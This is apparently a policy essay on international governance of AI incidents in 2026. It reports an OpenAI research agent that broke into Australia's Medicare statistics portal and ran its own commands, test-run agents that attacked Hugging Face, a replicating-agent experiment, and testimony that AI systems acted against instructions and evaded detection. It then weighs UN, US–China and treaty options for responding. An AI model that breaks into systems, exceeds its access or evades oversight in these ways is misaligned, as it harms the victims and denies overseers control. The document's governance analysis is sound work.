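On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then found a way to run its own commands on the Medicare server. It read internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

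This account comes from government emails and texts, which *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) sets out in order. The direct harm was slight, although three other government systems may also have been affected, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026). The case tests the objection well because the developer was in one country and the victim was another country's government.

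No law clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia. The incident did not meet California's definition of a critical safety incident, since nobody was hurt and the damage was nowhere near catastrophic. If it had, OpenAI would have reported it to California's emergency office, which may pass such reports to other state and federal authorities but need not inform a foreign government. EU law requires notice to European authorities, and it probably would not have covered minor harm from an internal agent even if the portal had been in Europe. Australia had only non-binding guidance for developers. Its privacy law requires organizations to report serious leaks of personal data they hold, so that duty would have fallen on the victim.

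The delay had three causes, and a duty to notify would have dealt with only one of them.

| Period | Days | Why Australia's leaders did not know | What could have shortened the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI had not recorded the breach | Better monitoring of its agents |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI had recorded it but told nobody in Australia | A duty to notify |
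| 10 to 19 September | 9 | The warning was in a public inbox, and then with technical staff | An agreed contact in each government |

OpenAI found the breach by 12 August, and possibly some days earlier, in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. If it had been required to report the breach within 72 hours of finding it, Australia would have heard by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. With a 15-day deadline like California's, Australia would have heard two weeks earlier, but neither deadline would have helped during the first 54 days.

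Australia was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours and did not confirm the flaw until 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it only after that.

Australia's government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. That legislation could require any company that sells AI services in Australia to report intrusions into Australian systems, and OpenAI would have a good reason to comply. National law can therefore close part of this gap without help from the developer's home country. This is harder for a country where the developer sells nothing, or whose market is small enough for the developer to leave. If every country wrote its own rule, developers would also face nearly 200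 definitions of an incident, each with its own reporting deadline and address.

The objection is weakest here, because the host country's regulators could have done everything their laws required and Australia would still have learned nothing.

### The same choice inside one country

In April 2024, four US senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, published a framework for federal oversight of extreme AI risks. It covered biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, but not loss of control as a separate danger. The senators wanted oversight of the most powerful models but did not decide who should provide it. They suggested a new body to coordinate existing agencies, a wider role for an existing department such as Commerce or Energy, or a new agency.

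That December, they and Senator Maggie Hassan introduced a bill to set up an AI Safety Review Office within an existing department, Commerce. The bill lapsed without a vote when the Congress ended in January 2025, and Romney retired from the Senate at the same time. Commerce kept its existing testing institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute still relies on companies' agreement to test their models.

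## Coordination among existing international bodies

Governments could leave every international agency's mandate as it is and get the agencies to work together on AI. This would be an international version of the four senators' idea of a body to coordinate existing agencies. It is the quickest remedy because it needs no treaty, and most of what governments have tried so far is some form of it.

### The case for coordination

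The argument has three premises: existing mandates together cover the sources of the risks, the bodies involved will share what they know in time for others to use it, and someone can decide who will deal with a danger that no mandate covers.

Gaps in coverage matter less if someone can assign the uncovered cases to an agency. Otherwise, the agencies can only exchange information about a danger that none of them has the authority to act on. The table shows whether any agency covers each risk and whether agencies share information about it.

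| Risk | Do existing mandates together cover the source? | Who has the information, and would they share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | No, although the cybercrime treaties cover people who release such a system | Response teams and hosting companies, which already exchange technical warnings |
| Loss of control | No, although the UN's scientific panel studies it | The developer, which owes no international body a report |
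| Mass persuasion | Partly, through UNESCO and the UN human rights office | The developer and whoever wrote the chatbot's instructions, who may want to hide them |
| Automated AI research | No, apart from UNESCO's non-binding Recommendation | The developer, which has commercial and security reasons for secrecy |
| Capabilities that affect several sectors | Only the effects, sector by sector | Developers and national security agencies, which share selectively |

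Adding mandates together helps less than one might expect, because none of the sector agencies has any authority over a model's developer.

When no international body has a mandate, the developer and its home government decide what to do, as they did when the US government took Anthropic's model offline. The Security Council can step in, but otherwise the situation is largely the same for all five risks. Information sharing is the most promising form of coordination, and most existing mechanisms are built around it.

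### The UN's working group, panel and Dialogue

A committee of senior UN officials set up the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI in October 2020. Its more than 50 member entities share information and work together to help governments build their skills, according to ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*. The ITU and UNESCO run its secretariat. The group wrote the 2024 white paper, so it can at least compile a shared account of the agencies' work. It cannot give the WHO or ICAO a new task, because each specialized agency answers to its own member states.

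The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025, resolution 79/325) created two further mechanisms, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. States adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025. It asks the Secretary-General to support both with the working group's help, but "within existing resources and mandates". This sensibly avoids duplication, but it also means that the working group cannot help with anything outside the agencies' current mandates.

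The panel's main product is an annual report, which the UN General Assembly wants to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It may also issue thematic briefs, such as the one on AI agents, and it updates member states up to twice a year, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. It reviews existing research and does none of its own, so it depends on what companies and outside researchers publish. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations in the first report because they thought these would politicize the evidence. The co-chairs are probably right, since governments that disagree about policy may still accept a shared account of the facts. But the panel can't decide who should act in an emergency if it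 stays out of policy.

The panel and the Dialogue deal only with non-military AI. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a July draft, limits both to "the non-military domain", and Telecomlive's *UN Resolution on AI Governance* describes the adopted resolution the same way. This limit suits general-purpose models poorly, because an army and a hospital may use the same one. If an agent escaped from a military laboratory, the panel could presumably study the civilian damage, but its remit would not cover the laboratory.

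The panel could get better information if governments supplied it. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* describes a risk assessment method, used by the WHO, ICAO and the IAEA, in which national authorities collect and analyse data and a UN body combines their reports. National AI institutes could do the same for the panel. This would cost the UN little, but reports would vary in quality and some would arrive late. Most governments have no frontier developer to report on, and those that do often rely on the developer to tell them what happened.

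The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. It does not negotiate agreements, and the UN gave it no new money from the regular budget, as Camelli and de Mooij (2026) explain in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its output is a summary by the two co-chairs. In consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Poorer governments have good reason for this priority, because many have no large computing centres, but it makes the Dialogue less likely to concentrate on loss of control or automated research.

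Timing is another problem. The Dialogue's meeting closed on 7 July, the day before OpenAI started its agents on ExploitGym. The Dialogue next meets in New York in May 2027 and currently has no mandate to meet after that. The panel's remit lasts three years (Tanner et al.).

Camelli and de Mooij want to use the two sessions to prepare a "roadmap" with six annexes, including a common framework for testing frontier models. Another annex would set out three ways to coordinate existing bodies: a council, an inter-agency mechanism or an observatory. The testing framework would be valuable because governments could compare one another's results. But a forum that doesn't negotiate can't adopt such a document, so governments would have to take it elsewhere.

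### The network of AI institutes

National testing institutes have their own network, which is better placed than the UN to share technical findings. It began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In 2025 several members tested the same AI agents in different languages for data leaks, fraud and hacking. The network has no treaty. Each member decides what to test and share, and none is required to act in response to any event.

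Pooling results can reveal faults that no single institute would recognize. Suppose a model takes a dangerous unauthorized action once in every 10,000 tasks, and ten institutes each run 5,000 different tasks. Any one institute has a 39% chance of seeing the fault at least once but only a 9% chance of seeing it at least twice, and its staff might need a second case to be persuaded that the first was no accident. If the ten institutes combine their results, they have a 96% chance of seeing it at least twice.

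The institutes would all have to describe incidents in the same way, and they would need permission to share findings. Companies give them access voluntarily and could withdraw it if findings leaked to a rival's government. China, one of the two countries whose developers matter most, is also absent from the network. Even so, the network could do more than the working group to detect loss of control, because some of the network's members test frontier models.

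### The US–China incident channel

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both governments announced this in separate statements. The American statement uses Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence". The two countries also plan to share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

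The White House did not define "incident," as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats, which would leave out most of the cases described so far. By mid-November, the two governments had not announced who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

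The obvious model is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. They exchange short, fixed-format messages at any hour about matters such as missile launches. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, sees a good reason to copy them. An American company's AI agents might accidentally break into Chinese infrastructure, perhaps including systems connected to nuclear command, and China might mistake this for an attack. A prompt and believable message could prevent a disaster, even if it did nothing to stop the agents.

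Al-Sayed also identifies the model's main weakness, which is that a government knows about its own missile launches but may know nothing about a company's agents. Suppose the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had attacked a Chinese power company instead, and everyone had found out at the same pace. Beijing could have asked Washington on 16 July about the attack, and American officials would honestly have replied that they knew nothing about it, because OpenAI did not connect its own test runs with the attack until 20 July. Four days of sincere denials might have made matters worse. The channel would therefore work much better if American and Chinese law required developers to report such incidents to their own governments within hours.

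Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement addresses military AI, which the UN panel and Dialogue leave out, but it doesn't cover an accident in a company's test. Washington also doesn't want the talks to grow into something larger. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

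### The Paris Call and two proposed compacts

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security includes companies, which the US–China channel leaves out. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

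The two agreements therefore have opposite weaknesses. The US and Chinese governments could compel their developers to stop a dangerous run if their laws allowed it, but they may not know about the run. OpenAI and Anthropic would know, but neither is headquartered in a country whose government signed the Paris Call. An alert under the Paris Call could still be useful, because other developers could check their own systems without waiting for a government to tell them to.

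Britain wants to bring the major governments together. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He plans to pursue it during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The G20 is a better forum than a group of willing middle-sized countries because it includes both the United States and China. But it works by consensus, has no permanent staff, and its statements are not legally binding. Stan reports that the US government has already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

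The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian research organization, launched a proposal for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks in Geneva on 6 July 2026, the day the UN Dialogue opened there. *The essential convergence* (2026), a notice from GCSP, the Geneva research centre that hosted the launch, reports that speakers looked for lessons in the Red Cross, the ban on landmines and arms control. Supporters of the landmine ban gave up on a forum that needed consensus and wrote their own treaty in 1997. It bound a large majority of the world's countries, but not the United States, China or Russia. A similar treaty on AI would miss most of the problem if it left out the US and China, because the US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to a UN panel estimate cited by Tanner and colleagues.

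| Agreement | Who decides | What triggers action | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | The two governments | A "serious incident", which they have not publicly defined | A political promise between two leaders |
| Paris Call | Each signatory for itself | A serious incident, with no deadline for the alert | A voluntary pledge |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | G20 members, by consensus | Nothing yet; members would have to agree on which incidents to disclose | Nothing yet, and probably only a political promise |
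| Compact on Extreme AI Risks (proposed) | Any states that take it up | Nothing yet | Nothing, unless states turn it into a treaty |

Chatham House, a London research institute, doubts that voluntary agreements will turn into anything stronger soon. The United States can regulate its companies at home and has little reason to accept limits from abroad, and China will not let outsiders inspect confidential model weights. The institute suspects that serious cooperation may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become clearly worse than agreeing. That seems plausible, and it is a reason to agree on definitions and contacts beforehand, because officials will have no time during a crisis to argue about what counts as an incident.

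### People displaced inside their own countries

The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, protects people who have fled across a border. People who flee soldiers but stay in their own country may need the same food, shelter and protection, yet for decades no agency was responsible for them. By 2005 there were more than 20 million of them, far more than the number of refugees.

The UN first tried coordination without a lead agency. Under this "collaborative approach", agencies agreed on how to share the work in each country, and any agency could decline a task. The results were patchy, most visibly in Darfur, the region of Sudan where war displaced well over a million people in 2003 and 2004.

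In 2005, the committee that brings together the heads of the main aid organizations assigned a lead agency to each kind of aid work. UNHCR took on protection, shelter and camps for people displaced by conflict, UNICEF took water and sanitation, and the WHO took health. Each lead agency also became a "provider of last resort", which meant it had to try to fill any serious gap that nobody else would. Later guidance made this duty depend on access, security and funding.

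A 2010 evaluation for the committee found clearer leadership and fewer gaps, although the new system often left out local authorities and charities. The system worked as well as it did because the agencies already knew how to run camps and dig wells, and donors were willing to pay. UNHCR also didn't need a new treaty, because the General Assembly had already allowed it to help displaced people at the Secretary-General's request and with the consent of the state concerned.

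That need for consent can also make the system fail, because the government that must admit aid workers is sometimes the one that drove people from their homes. In 2009, Sudan expelled 13 foreign aid groups. The lead agencies were also responsible only for the effects of displacement, so UNHCR could shelter a family but had no power over the army that burned its village.

### The year 2000 problem

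Many older computers stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might have treated the new year as 1900. The fault could affect power stations, banks, hospitals and aircraft on the same day, and no agency was responsible for all of them. In February 1999 governments set up the International Y2K Cooperation Center, with UN backing and World Bank money. It had a small staff and no power to give orders. It worked through national coordinators, organized regional meetings, passed on advice about repairs, and collected reports as midnight arrived in each country. It closed a few months later.

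Few serious failures occurred. It is hard to say how much credit the center deserves, because countries that had done little to prepare also did fairly well. The center did at least show that a small office can quickly get information moving between sectors and governments.

The conditions were unusually good, however. Everyone knew the deadline and understood the fault, no attacker was adapting to the repairs, and every computer owner had a strong reason to fix it. Companies still hesitated to admit problems for fear of lawsuits, so in 1998 the US Congress passed a law that kept honest disclosures from being used against them in most cases. AI developers have the same fear, and a similar law might make them more willing to report problems. It would need limits, since the critics of OpenAI described earlier want companies to face more liability.

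Under a side arrangement, Russian officers spent the turn of the year 2000 at an American air force base in Colorado, watching missile-warning data with American officers so that neither side would mistake a computer fault for an attack. Officials using the US–China channel on AI would have no such shared data and would have to rely on what the other side told them.

### Diseases that pass between animals and people

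No single agency is responsible for bird flu or rabies, because farms, wildlife and hospitals have different regulators. The WHO, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health have worked together formally on such diseases since 2010, and the UN Environment Programme joined them in 2022. The four share an early-warning system, an expert panel and a plan of action.

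This fits the first premise of the case for coordination better than anything in AI does. Each agency has a mandate over part of the source, and together they could invite a fourth agency that already had the wildlife expertise they lacked. The ITU and UNESCO cannot do the same for AI, because no agency has a mandate over frontier developers.

Cooperation has still been weaker than the plan suggests. The plan isn't binding, each agency has its own budget and governing body, and all of them depend on governments for prompt information. When bird flu spread among American dairy cattle in 2024, scientists abroad complained that US authorities had initially published genetic data on the virus without saying when and where they had collected the samples. The agencies could ask for more data but could not collect it from American farms themselves.

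### Whether AI could have a lead agency of last resort

Of the three precedents, displacement is the closest to a mandate gap in AI. It suggests that agencies without a leader will keep leaving the same cases to one another. Governments could name a lead agency for AI incidents that fall outside every agency's mandate. The ITU is one candidate, because it helps run the working group and already works with national response teams. But the principle that the International Court of Justice applied to the WHO would limit what the ITU could take on. An office within the UN would have a stronger legal basis, since the UN has general powers. Since January 2025, the UN has had an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which Camelli and de Mooij describe as its central hub for coordinating digital policy.

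Suppose the replicating agent described earlier had reached machines in four countries in a real escape instead of an experiment, and such an office had existed. A response team in one country would report the first copy. The office would then call a named official in each of the other three, pass on the technical signs of infection, and ask them to get the hosting companies to switch the copies off. It would record which countries had acted and warn everyone else. A small staff could do this. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes five or six people, allowing for holidays and illness.

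The AI office could not shut down servers itself, whereas an aid agency acting as a last resort can put up tents. If a government or company refused a request, the office could only ask again or make the refusal public. It also could not demand a developer's logs, so it would learn about most incidents no sooner than the victims did. In the Medicare portal case, an agreed contact in Canberra could have shortened the three-month delay by at most nine days.

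A lead agency would be best suited to self-replication, because several countries have to act at once, response teams already know how to cooperate, and few governments would want to protect the copies. It could also pass warnings between sectors when a shared model fails, provided the cause is not a secret like December's cryptographic weaknesses. For loss of control inside a company, it would mostly collect voluntary reports. It would be a poor choice for persuasion, because many governments would distrust any international office that decided what counted as an incident. It could do almost nothing about automated AI research, which may produce no incident to report.

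A named office might also do harm if governments treated its existence as proof that someone was in charge. Its founders could reduce that danger by publishing a list of what the office has no authority to do, and by running exercises in which a developer stays silent or a country refuses to act. The exercises would also show governments which powers they still needed to assign.

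## Giving an existing body a wider mandate

A coordinating office could pass on warnings, but it could not demand a developer's records or stop a test. Governments would have to grant those powers, and they could give them to an existing organization. They have widened organizations' mandates several times, sometimes within months of a disaster.

### The legal routes

The most secure way to widen an organization's mandate is to amend its founding treaty, because nobody can then dispute the new power. It is also the slowest, since most members must ratify the change at home. In 1999 the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) voted to enlarge its board, a fairly modest reform. Twenty-five years later, too few had ratified the amendment for it to take effect.

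Some treaties let members adopt binding rules without ratification. The World Health Organization (WHO) can issue regulations on a short list of subjects, including the international spread of disease, and they bind every member that does not reject them in time. The United States rejected a set of amendments this way in 2025. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has a similar procedure, called tacit acceptance, for the technical parts of its main safety treaty. A change takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.

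Members can also decide that the existing treaty already allows what they want, or the Security Council can impose a duty on every state.

| Route | Votes needed | Ratifications needed | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the UN Charter | Two-thirds of the General Assembly's members | 129 of 193, including all five permanent members of the Security Council | All members |
| Amending the WHO's or IAEA's founding treaty | Two-thirds of those voting | Two-thirds of the members | All members |
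| New WHO regulations | Simple majority | None | Members that do not reject them |
| New IMO safety rules | Two-thirds of those voting | None | Parties that do not object |
| A broad reading of existing powers | The body's normal majority | None | The organization, though unwilling states may not cooperate |
| Security Council resolution | 9 of 15, with no veto | None | All UN members |

### Powers that a treaty implies

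In September 1948, gunmen from Lehi, a Jewish underground militia, killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine, in Jerusalem. The UN wanted compensation from the state responsible, but nothing in the Charter gave it the right to bring such a claim. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could bring one.

In the 1949 opinion *Reparation for Injuries*, the judges found that the UN has powers that the Charter does not list if they are "essential to the performance of its duties". They reasoned that states had given the UN tasks it could carry out only through agents, sometimes in dangerous places. To stay independent, those agents had to be able to rely on the UN for protection instead of on their own governments. The UN therefore had to be able to claim compensation for harm done to them. The judges decided this by eleven votes to four.

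One of the four, the American judge Green Hackworth, wanted a narrower rule, under which a power could be implied only from another power that the treaty expressly grants, and not from the organization's general purposes. Under this rule, the power of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) to write technical standards might imply a power to collect data for them, but hardly a power to inspect an AI company. The majority's rule is broader, but it probably leads to the same result. The ITU and its predecessor have done their job since 1865 without inspecting software developers, so it is hard to call such inspections essential. The court's refusal in 1996 to imply a power for the WHO also supports this conclusion.

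The UN itself has more room to interpret its mandate broadly. The Charter does not mention peacekeeping, yet the UN sent peacekeepers to Egypt in 1956 and to the Congo in 1960. When France and the Soviet Union refused to pay for the Congo mission, the International Court of Justice advised in 1962 that its costs were legitimate UN expenses because the mission served the UN's purpose of maintaining peace. Both countries still refused to pay. An organization can lose the money and cooperation of members that reject a broad reading of its mandate, even if that reading is legally sound.

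### Five mandates that grew

By the 1990s the WHO's International Health Regulations required states to report only three diseases: cholera, plague and yellow fever. The World Health Assembly asked for a revision in 1995, after outbreaks of plague in India and Ebola in what was then Zaire, but the work was still unfinished eight years later, when SARS, a new respiratory disease, spread from China and killed 774 people. China had concealed early cases, which the regulations had not required it to report because SARS was not one of the three diseases. In May 2005 the Assembly adopted new regulations that cover any event that may become an international health emergency, whatever its cause. They also let the WHO follow up reports that do not come from governments.

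After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments feared that terrorists would use ships next. IMO members adopted a ship and port security code in December 2002 through tacit acceptance. A port can turn away a ship that lacks a valid security certificate, so shipowners had a commercial reason to comply even though the IMO cannot punish them.

The same attacks changed the IAEA's work. Its founding statute does not mention terrorists, but the agency had advised states on guarding nuclear material since the 1970s. In March 2002 its board approved a plan against nuclear terrorism that offered states advice and training, using the agency's existing powers and voluntary contributions. Creating binding duties to protect nuclear plants and material required an amendment to a separate treaty. States adopted the amendment in 2005, but it did not take effect until 2016.

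A joint team from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the UN identified who used chemical weapons in Syria until Russia vetoed the team's renewal in 2017. Britain called a special session of the OPCW's members after a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, was poisoned with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. The members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible for attacks in Syria, which met the required two-thirds of votes cast. An amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention would have failed, because a single vote against blocks one. Russia said the decision exceeded the convention and has rejected the investigators' authority ever since.

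Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from private groups, began with a proposal by President George W. Bush in September 2003. The need became more obvious after the exposure of a network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology. Several governments complained that the Council's 15 members were making law for all other countries, and supporters replied that a treaty would take too long to negotiate. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously in April 2004.

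| New task | Trigger | Time from trigger to adoption | Time from adoption to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO: any international health emergency | Global alert on SARS, March 2003 | 26 months | 25 months |
| IMO: ship and port security | September 2001 attacks | 15 months | 19 months |
| IAEA: advice on nuclear terrorism | September 2001 attacks | 6 months | Almost none |
| IAEA-backed treaty: binding protection duties | September 2001 attacks | 46 months | Nearly 11 years |
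| OPCW: naming attackers | Salisbury attack, March 2018 | Under 4 months | About a year |
| Security Council: Resolution 1540 | US proposal, September 2003 | 7 months | None, though national laws took years |

The two IAEA rows had the same trigger and nearly the same subject, so they give the cleanest comparison of speed. Advice took six months, while binding duties took more than 14 years.

### The failure in Dubai

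In 2012, some ITU members tried to widen its role without a disaster having prompted them. At a meeting in Dubai to revise telecommunication rules dating from 1988, Russia and several Arab states wanted the new rules to cover parts of the internet, including the system of names and numbers that directs traffic. ICANN, a private nonprofit based in California, already coordinated that system, and the United States firmly opposed any change.

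The sponsors withdrew their draft, but the conference added a non-binding resolution encouraging the ITU to take a larger part in internet policy. The chairman took it as approved after an informal show of support late at night, which some delegates had not understood to be a decision. The resolution and the article on spam described earlier were together unacceptable to many governments, and 89 of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the treaty did so. Most of the countries that refused kept applying the 1988 rules, so the world ended up with two sets of telecommunication rules.

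### What the successes had in common

In every successful case, a recent attack or scandal helped by showing what the old mandate missed, but a disaster alone is not enough. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The talks on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention still collapsed that December, because the US government had decided against inspections earlier that year.

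The new tasks were also close to the old ones. The WHO still dealt with outbreaks, the IMO with ships, and the OPCW with chemical weapons, so each could build on its existing staff, contacts and procedures. It also helped that WHO staff had been working on a revision for years when SARS appeared, so governments did not have to start from nothing.

American support may have mattered most. The United States backed all five successful changes and opposed the one in Dubai. Six cases cannot prove a rule, particularly when five are well known because they succeeded. But the pattern is discouraging for AI, because the United States hosts most frontier developers and its companies would bear much of the burden of any new mandate. The AI incidents of 2026 were also weak triggers by comparison, since they embarrassed companies and governments but killed nobody.

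### Three agencies that could host AI

The three agencies below have each been at work on AI for some time. The Security Council is included for comparison.

| Host | Closeness of the task | Expertise | Money | The US and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | Networks and technical standards, not developers | Telecommunications engineers and standards writers | Roughly 160 million Swiss francs a year; has asked for more for AI | Both members |
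| UNESCO | Ethics of AI, from research to termination | Ethics, education and media | Losing the US contribution, about 8% of its budget | China only, from 2027 |
| IAEA | Nuclear energy and materials | Inspection and the protection of secrets | Over €400 million a year, committed to nuclear work | Both members |
| Security Council | Any threat to international peace | None of its own, but it can hire experts | Depends on the UN budget and members' contributions | Both members, with vetoes |

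The ITU has the best membership of the three. Besides 194 states, it admits companies and universities, which help write its standards but have no vote. It could produce a common format for AI incident reports without a new mandate, and the network of national AI institutes needs something like this. It would need a new mandate to regulate developers, and states that feared a small extension of its role towards the internet in 2012 would be unlikely to accept a much larger one. The conference that can amend the ITU's constitution met in November 2026 and is not due to meet again until 2030.

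UNESCO's members could turn its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI into a treaty by a two-thirds vote, and the treaty would bind the states that ratified it. They did something similar for culture in 2005, when they voted 148 to 2 for a convention protecting countries' right to support their own films, music and books. The United States and Israel voted against it. The convention took effect in 2007, and the United States has never joined. A UNESCO treaty on AI could probably win as large a majority and still not cover most of the leading AI companies if the United States stayed out.

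Unlike the other bodies, the IAEA has inspectors who are used to entering sensitive sites and keeping what they learn confidential. But all the functions in its statute concern atomic energy, so even a generous reading would not cover AI models. An amendment would need about 120 ratifications, which would probably take a long time, judging by the amendment to enlarge the agency's board. The inspectors also depend on the cooperation of governments that already distrust them, and a dispute over access to American or Chinese data centres could disrupt nuclear inspections. The agency could still train another body's inspectors without amending its statute.

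States could not soon give the ITU, the IAEA or UNESCO power over AI developers. The first two would need a kind of change that states have resisted or ratified very slowly, and the United States, the country UNESCO would most need, is leaving it.

### The Security Council takes up loss of control

The Security Council does not need a wider mandate, because the Charter lets it decide for itself what threatens international peace. In 2014 it declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa such a threat, although nobody was using the virus as a weapon.

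The UN Security Council was slow to take up AI. Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on the subject in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*. South Korea held another in September 2025, at which Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, called "resilience" the only way forward (United Nations, *10005th Meeting (PM)*). That December, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and security that acknowledged both AI's potential and the risks of irresponsible use, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

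France held the Council's presidency in September 2026 and used it to call a meeting of ministers on the 23rd. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, says that France acted because of the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. He adds that it would be naive to think governments had heard about all of them.

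According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France's legal argument was that AI falls within the Council's purview because it makes dual-use knowledge, which can serve peaceful or harmful ends, easier to get in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, went further, saying that any technology affecting warfare, sovereignty and stability is "squarely within the purview of the Council", as quoted in The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Brown also warned against regulating AI too much.

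France's argument is sound for weapons and hacking, where the Council has long been active. It is weaker for loss of control, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not serving anyone's hostile purpose. The Ebola precedent would be a better basis for that risk. The argument barely applies to mass persuasion or automated AI research. But no court routinely reviews what the Council calls a threat, so in practice a proposal on AI would depend much more on votes than on legal argument.

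### What the scientist and the companies asked for

Yoshua Bengio of the UN's scientific panel briefed the ministers, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Bengio described systems that had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. The companies say that competition keeps them from slowing down, but Bengio replied that their own choices had produced the race (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

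OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said their companies had sometimes slowed releases for safety reasons, but that voluntary restraint was not enough (Swartz, *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks*, 2026). Altman said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

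Their specific requests, most of which are reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), would require different things of the Council.

| Speaker | Main requests | What the Council could do about them |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Licences for frontier AI; a common definition of incidents and a shared way to report them; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | Require states to license developers and report incidents |
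| Altman | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast incident reports; secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities | Require reports, but leave the standards to technical experts |
| Amodei | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways to verify what models can do; common tests; notice of globally significant incidents | Adopt the ban quickly, since it is close to Resolution 1540 |
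| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents; mandatory sharing of agents' full records; more open-source AI | Require companies to keep records and give them to investigators |

All four wanted better reporting of incidents, so that is the most promising subject for an agreement. They differed on openness. Delangue thought the greatest danger was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. Publishing agents' full records would help defenders learn from an attack, but the records might contain private data or working attack methods. Sharing them with investigators first seems a reasonable compromise.

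Altman and Amodei's requests warrant some suspicion because the rules they wanted would also bind their competitors. But Bengio, who has no such interest, asked for stricter rules. Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, said governments could not ignore companies that admitted they could not be left to prevent disaster on their own. He wanted a single set of global standards, according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). This differed greatly from Lammy's "resilience" a year earlier.

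### The American and Chinese answers

Borenstein and Peltz report that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with a "new global governance structure". He offered instead to share the technology's benefits with allies and partners. The same speech included his warning, quoted earlier, against a drift "toward global governance", but still left room for international dialogue.

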